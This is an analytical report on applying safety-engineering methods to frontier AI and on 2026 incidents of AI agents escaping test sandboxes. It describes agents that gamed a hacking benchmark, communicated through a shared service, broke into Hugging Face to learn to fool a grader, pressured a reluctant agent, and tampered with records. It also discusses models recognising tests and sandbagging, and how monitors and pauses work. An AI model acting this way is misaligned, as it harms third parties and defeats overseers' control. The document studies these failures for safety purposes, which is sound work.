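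Sabotaging an AI system to teach people a lesson would also harm victims who had not agreed to it. Investigators would probably identify the saboteur, and the public might then blame that person, distrust others who warn about AI, and learn very little about how such systems fail by accident. Researchers can produce dangerous behaviour in a closed laboratory and publish what they find, which gives people much of the same information without hurting anyone.

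## Safety engineering applied to frontier AI, 2022 to 2026

AI companies and researchers have begun to borrow the methods other industries use to find dangers before an accident. They write safety cases, estimate probabilities, analyse hazards and layer safeguards. Engineers developed these methods for machines they understood much better than anyone understands a frontier model, and none of those machines could detect when someone was testing it.

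### Safety cases before AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases spread to the oil industry after an accident much deadlier than any at a British reactor.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not gas-tight. That evening the other pump stopped. The night crew, apparently unaware that the valve was missing, started the first pump, and the leaking gas exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

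Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator show the regulator that it had found its major hazards and controlled them. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to do this offshore, in a document called a safety case. An operator knows its platform better than any inspector, so it makes sense for the operator to write the safety case. But this also means that people who want the platform to run write the argument that it is safe.

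The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case too. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the safety case the year before with more than 40% of the listed hazards still marked "open".

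Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the document as paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. The Nimrod crash supports her argument, although a badly done hazard analysis would also have missed the hot pipe.

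### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, had already sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but outside controls would stop it.
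- It could get past the controls, but it can be trusted to behave well.
- Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Inability is the easiest of these to argue. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out an inability argument about hacking. They broke the main claim into smaller ones until each was specific enough to check. They also wanted developers to write down "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The last column of the table below gives some likely ones.

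| Claim | What supports it | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack | It helps with neither known nor new kinds of attack | Several small risks may add up to a large one |
| It does not help with known kinds of attack | It cannot help even in the easiest dangerous case, such as making a non-expert as effective as a trainee hacker against vital infrastructure | A model may fail at something easy and still manage something harder |
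| It cannot help in that case | It does no better than a trainee on practice hacking exercises | The exercises may be unlike real attacks |
| It does no better than a trainee | Test results, with and without a person helping the model | The testers may not have brought out its full ability |
| It enables no new kinds of attack | Monitoring after release, and a plan to respond | The first such attack may do the damage |

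A safety argument that needs several claims to be true is less certain than any one of them. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 99% sure that all ten are true, a developer would need to be about 99.9% sure of each. A false claim would undermine the argument, but it would not by itself make the model dangerous.

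The last row is the weakest for irrecoverable failures. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so Goemans and colleagues rely on noticing new attacks after release and revising the safety case, which is ordinary learning from accidents. This approach also works badly for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

The argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe also stops working as models improve. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The developer of a model at that level has to argue instead that its controls work or that the model behaves well, and both are much harder to demonstrate than a lack of ability.

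### Safety cases for training

Feakins and colleagues, who are assurance researchers, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of the method. In other industries, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the machine is scrapped. AI safety cases have mostly been about whether a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has shown much less about its safety than the engine's makers have about theirs.

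OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, covers the earlier stage, training. It applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

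Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main steps:

1. Before starting or continuing a training run, the team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
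4. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses every run it affects.

The dissent partly answers Leveson's objection, because someone now has the job of arguing that the run is unsafe. The automatic pause is fail-safe like Westinghouse's brake, because the run stops if nobody is paying attention.

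The vetoes are less reassuring, since the engineers at Morton Thiokol also argued against launching Challenger and their managers overruled them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. Aircraft carriers went further and let even the most junior sailor stop a landing. Mowshowitz also doubts that meeting every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though he still wants the company to meet them.

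The guidelines leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company was now using safety cases and required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and again before its release to the public.

A company that checks its own safety case is in the position Boeing was in when its employees did much of the FAA's checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep access to confidential information and defines four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer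 hold, which for AI might be within days.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, lists the claims they will check:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
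- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. The claim about training seems especially useful because the assessors can check it against training records, without relying on how the model behaves in front of them.

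### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a boiler holds the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching. The model's test results are then weak evidence of how it will behave in use. In 2024 Anthropic sketched parts of a safety case for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. If such a model deliberately failed the exercises in the hacking test above, it would pass the test.

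A well-known precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that code deliberately and investigators could eventually find it, whereas a model can learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it.

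Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without misbehaving. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. But if it always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise count towards n.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Worst failure rate the results allow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
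| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The tester usually doesn't know which row applies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated set of tests, according to the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. That figure is a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. It is also a year old, and more capable models are probably better at spotting tests.

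Needham and colleagues measured the ability more directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When models recognise tests, a safety measure can also look better than it is. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert misbehaviour in tests fell from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues cite this as an example of reducing a risk. But OpenAI and Apollo also found that models misbehaved less when they identified a situation as a test, and that the trained models made that identification more often. They could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

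Under OpenAI's new guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set a rate at which the run must not proceed. This is sensible, but it gives a team under pressure a reason to train away the visible signs of recognition, and the model might then keep recognising tests without showing it. The guidelines address a similar problem by hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that scores the model, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning.

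Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly monitor real use to catch everyday deception, but this doesn't help with an act that would be catastrophic the first time.

Tests can still find real faults. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. A test that finds misbehaviour is much stronger evidence than one that finds none, since a model is unlikely to fake misbehaviour.

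### Putting a number on the risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the risks from an AI system. Analysts examine what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace how each of these could lead to harm in the wider world, then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The advantage is that other people can see and dispute each assumption.

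The inputs to these risk estimates are the weak point. Rasmussen's team could at least look up how often valves stuck, but nobody has comparable data on how often a model helps a criminal group past the hardest step of an attack, so analysts ask experts to estimate it.

Suppose experts estimate how often criminals will use a model to carry out a major attack, and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

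| Input | Best guess | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups interested each year | 20 | 6.7 | 60 |
| Share that try | 25% | 8.3% | 75% |
| Share the model gets past the hardest step | 10% | 3.3% | 30% |
| Share that then complete the attack | 10% | 3.3% | 30% |
| Share that nobody stops | 20% | 6.7% | 60% |
| **Attacks per year** | **1 in 100** | **1 in 24,000** | **2.4** |

If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the answer is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in each direction (3 raised to the power √5), which would still be useful. But experts read the same papers and talk to one another, so they may all be too optimistic. In the extreme case, the answer could be 243 times too high or too low (3⁵).

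Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is too much, such as how much a model may raise the chance that criminals do a given amount of damage. It would use that limit to work out which abilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, and base its day-to-day decisions mainly on tests of those abilities. Speed limits work in much the same way, since a police officer can measure a car's speed but not its probability of killing someone. The company still has to guess at the risks, but it does so once, before a particular release is at stake.

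Goemans and colleagues used no numbers in their hacking argument because they thought a numerical limit would suggest more precision than the field has. They may be right for now, but a company in a hurry can interpret "no unacceptable risk" too loosely.

Companies also have to decide how bad an outcome must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage would reach such a threshold. It should count as a hazard well before that. The vapour releases at Texas City in the ten years before the explosion killed nobody, but they had the same source as the explosion.

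If a failure could end humanity, its severity seems infinite, and multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop reducing risk when further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth. But if the loss really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so the developer could never stop. British regulators also use ceilings above which a risk is normally intolerable whatever the benefit. The guideline for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, but AI has no agreed ceiling.

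### Hazard analysis

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applied Leveson's ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argued that choices about the model alone can't make an AI system safe, and that the analysis has to include the people who use it, those it affects and the institutions around it. In the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the company's decision to put one person in the car instead of two mattered at least as much as the software.

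Simon Mylius tried the method on a frontier system in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He took a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company, listed the control actions that could be unsafe and examined how some of them might come about. He concluded that STPA found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This was a single exercise on a hypothetical system, so it gives little evidence of how much safer STPA would make a real one.

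OpenAI's monitoring, as Help Net Security describes it, is a convenient real case for this kind of analysis. Software inspects the model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. An analyst would examine how the pause command could go wrong.

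| Ways the command can be unsafe | "Pause the model" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The monitor misses the behaviour, or staff wrongly dismiss the alert |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | The pause interrupts the model halfway through repairing a vital system |
| Someone gives it too late | The model does the damage within the hour that the targets allow |
| Someone ends it too soon | The model resumes before anyone has found the cause |

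The third row is the most useful here. An hour is fast for a committee, but software can do a lot in that time, so the hour is acceptable only if something else limits what the model can do in the meantime.

The fourth step of STPA, working out why an unsafe command might happen, is harder to apply to an AI model. An analyst could have worked out why the Mars Polar Lander's legs would send a false signal, but often can't say why a model would do something dangerous. STPA also relies on accurate feedback, and some of the feedback about a model is its own account of what it is doing, which may be wrong.

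### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI describes its protections as defence in depth. It trains models to behave well, monitors them and confines them in sandboxes (closed computing environments). It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

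*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, 2025) examines whether AI safeguards might fail together. It considers seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and compares which techniques would fail under which conditions. The comparison rests on reasoning because nobody has failure records for most of these techniques.

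The same exercise works for a developer's main layers of protection. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Layer | The model hides its aims | The model is better at hacking than expected | The company is in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training it to behave well | May fail | Holds | Weaker |
| Tests before release | May fail | Weaker | Weaker |
| Monitoring | Weaker | May fail | Weaker |
| Sandbox | Holds | May fail | Weaker |

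No single technical problem in the table defeats all four layers, which is a good reason to have several. But a model that hides its aims and is also unexpectedly good at hacking could get past all of them, and both problems become more likely as models become more capable. Haste also weakens all the layers at once, as it did the safeguards at Boeing.

Developers may be adding another common cause of failure. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If a defending model and the model it watches were trained similarly, they may share blind spots, as Knight and Leveson's students did. A simple device that cuts the network connection would share fewer blind spots with the model being watched.

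### Borrowed words and the nuclear comparison

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants and AI systems, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers use terms such as "safety" and "risk" loosely. She wanted them to assess a system for a defined setting, as carmakers do when they specify which roads an automated car can handle. In a later paper, Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established methods with vaguer ones and set risk limits that the public should set.

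Their complaint about who sets the limits is hard to answer. Their demand for a defined setting of use is harder to meet, because people buy general-purpose models to do things nobody listed in advance. A developer could still define the setting for an agent that runs a power grid, and refuse to sell the agent for that purpose until the setting is defined.

Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful than Khlaaf. They think hazard logs, lists of remaining risks and named people responsible for accepting those risks would transfer well to frontier AI. They expect mathematical proof to be hard to apply to models this complex.

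Others want AI companies to imitate the nuclear industry more closely. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay about it in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to have backup systems like those that keep human error from causing disaster at nuclear plants and busy airports. He also thinks new rules will not be enough. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying, "We need to talk about culture."

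Many researchers think comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison and collects the critics' reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

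Hatz replies that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where they differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve America's lead, and a rival might see a similar plan for AI the same way. One study in her review found that spending on safety can increase the danger in a race if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

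Most of the critics' reasons concern treaties and inspections more than engineering. For engineers, the important difference is how well they understand the machine. Sandia's designers could build a weapon that failed safe in a fire because they could measure the temperatures at which its parts melted. Nobody has found a property of a trained model that is as dependable as a melting point. Developers can still rely on a dependable safeguard outside the model by training it on computers with no internet connection, but that protection ends when a customer gives the finished agent a browser and a password.

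## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026, and what followed

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face suffered a loss, but nobody reported deaths from this or similar incidents that year. These incidents were near misses for a catastrophe, and they are useful only if people find the causes and make changes in response.

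### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can attack software. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some may have no solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found that a shared internal service that supplied their software also let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but both barriers depended partly on that service, which made this a common-cause failure.

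METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

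The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers without solving the exercises. But they expected the scoring software to check their method too, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the software didn't check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

Of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. A few agents refused to join the attack. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, but carried on after a second agent wrote "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

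By the end, the agents had administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's systems and had copied some of its private code. Hugging Face said the agents had seen only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking exercises, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

No safeguard at OpenAI stopped the attack. It faded from 12 July because many agents' runs had ended and the others had learned little about the scoring software. The damage stayed small largely because the agents were looking for something harmless. If they had entered a hospital's systems, they could still have done damage by accident. A week earlier, they had knocked out OpenAI's own software service by using it too heavily.

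### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents' activity in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
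| 4–5 July | The shared service crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Began stopping the tests and investigating |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request, because Hugging Face had already cancelled those passwords and keys. OpenAI told the public it was responsible on 21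 July.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once it knew, but it found out nine days after the break-in began. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the warning was seen by people other than those who needed it.

OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, although even a weaker monitor would have had 70,000 messages it could have flagged.

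### Other incidents

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

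California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. The complaint also says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Not all of the 80 cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

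Mistakes in setting up sandboxes are a recurring cause of these break-ins. Companies were testing whether their newest models were safe to release, but the tests were themselves dangerous because the models ran with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Pauses and restarts

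OpenAI reported that it had shut down work on the related research models by 23 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running. The company had lost track of it, and nothing suggests that the model was resisting shutdown.

In August OpenAI paused some training of its upcoming models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI strengthened its security, but on 20 September an agent in training got past the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI then paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

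Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Other releases went ahead. In December OpenAI said it would give more developers and businesses access to its Astra models, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

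OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, a step Anthropic also took. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, OpenAI built an imitation internet for them, with copies of web pages and its own search index. It also asked agents to attack the new barriers, which is a much better way to find weaknesses than learning of them from another company's announcement. Some agents got through, and OpenAI fixed several of the weaknesses they found.

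OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that a model must get permission from Control Room before producing output. The system is fail-safe, because the models stop if it breaks down. But it can stop only models that run through it, so OpenAI keeps checking for any that don't.

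### Could anyone outside OpenAI investigate?

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers. This was unusually good access for an AI incident, but much less than an air crash investigator would have.

| | Air crash in the United States | Hugging Face break-in |
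|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | The law gives the job to the NTSB | OpenAI invited them |
| Who set the limits | The NTSB | OpenAI and the investigators agreed seven questions; OpenAI set the dates |
| What they left out | Nothing that bears on the cause | Safeguards, earlier incidents, OpenAI's response and how training produced the behaviour |
| Who could remove information from the report | The NTSB, within legal limits | OpenAI, if the information was not public |
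| Who can stop the machines | The FAA | OpenAI |

OpenAI had the power to remove information, but Wijk and colleagues say it did not use that power to hide anything important, except in the cases their report identifies. The investigation's narrow scope was a bigger problem, because they could establish what the agents did but not whether OpenAI's repairs would work or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

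The evidence was also less trustworthy than a flight recorder's. Agents had tampered with about 7% of the records in the investigators' collection, apparently in small experiments. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The investigators say they could not rule out that the model misled them.

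The investigators also could not run the research model that led the attack. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models and examine their training data. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went further and wanted the law to require companies to give investigators the same access the NTSB has.

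The four outside assessors that OpenAI signed up in November will have deeper access than the six days allowed in August. One of them, METR, will examine the company's largest training run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors still depend on the company's consent.

The California lawsuit shows why aviation protects people who report their mistakes. The complaint uses OpenAI's own figure of 80 incidents, and a company whose disclosures are used against it may disclose less next time. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that every major AI lab faces the same problem.

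NASA's reporting scheme would be only a partial model, because it protects individuals and does not cover accidents. It would suit the on-call employee who let the test continue on 27 June better than it would suit the company. California already prohibits AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers.

No outside body ordered any of OpenAI's pauses. California is asking a court for an injunction that might eventually require a pause, but courts work slowly. The European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but that would not stop a model still in training.

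### What companies must report

Three laws now set reporting duties for the most capable models.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
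| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; an accompanying voluntary code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, so it would have met any of these deadlines. A deadline that starts at discovery does not address the nine days before discovery, when OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing.

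California's definition also leaves out many near misses. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face incident qualified. A rule better suited to learning from near misses would require a confidential report whenever an agent leaves its sandbox without permission, even if no one is hurt, as no one was when pilots misread the Dulles approach six weeks before the TWA crash.

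### Are AI companies drifting or learning?

Some researchers think the organisations are a bigger problem than the models. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety depends on people and incentives as much as on software, and that AI companies share habits that preceded older disasters, such as constantly rushing and disliking bad news. It recommends that companies have senior safety staff, reward habitual critics and examine themselves honestly after near misses. David Robinson, thinking along the same lines, has called for backup systems at AI companies.

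One of their examples closely resembles the July incident. Boeing told regulators that a system on the 737 MAX was safe partly because a similar one had worked on a military tanker. OpenAI had likewise tested its sandbox before July, but the tests had not revealed how these agents could combine unknown flaws.

Kroll and colleagues are less convincing when they reject questions about the risk of AI itself and of hypothetical future systems. A better-run company would probably have stopped the test in June, but the danger also depends on the model's capability, because a weak model won't break into another company even if the organisation running it is just as careless.

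*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to AI companies and identifies four ways organisations come to accept danger. It mentions the Hugging Face incident only briefly, but the incident offers evidence on all four.

| How organisations drift | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Hacking tests resumed two days after staff found that agents had taken over a service | OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a release |
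| Taking past success as proof of safety | Staff let a test continue after the June alert | OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" |
| Information that doesn't reach the right people | Leaders in July did not grasp what a team had seen in May | OpenAI published a 37-page account of its failures |
| Weak outside oversight | OpenAI limited the outside investigation | Four outside assessors began work under wider agreements |

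The evidence of drift mostly predates the break-in and the evidence of learning mostly follows it, as is usual when people learn from accidents. The September escape shows that the first repairs were not enough, but OpenAI's detection had improved greatly. In July its agents were online for 11 days before the alert that exposed them. In September, even by California's account, detection took minutes. Taking training offline also went further than fixing the latest vulnerability, just as ending the airborne alert flights went further than improving the bombs.

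Companies might not learn as well from a warning that was easier to miss. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents in that incident left tens of thousands of readable messages and wrote down their reasoning, but a more capable group might leave much less evidence.

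Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at what prompts a company to change its safety policy. Changes in response to new information about safety would suggest learning, while loosening in response to competition would suggest drift.

OpenAI's changes since July pass this test because they followed its own incidents. Anthropic's most important change of the year looks more like drift. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

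The argument is reasonable for one company, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Airlines avoid this problem because the FAA grounds every aircraft of a type at once, so no airline loses passengers to a rival that keeps flying it. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, after its own models broke into real systems. A voluntary pause would be much harder to sustain if the danger took two years to fix.
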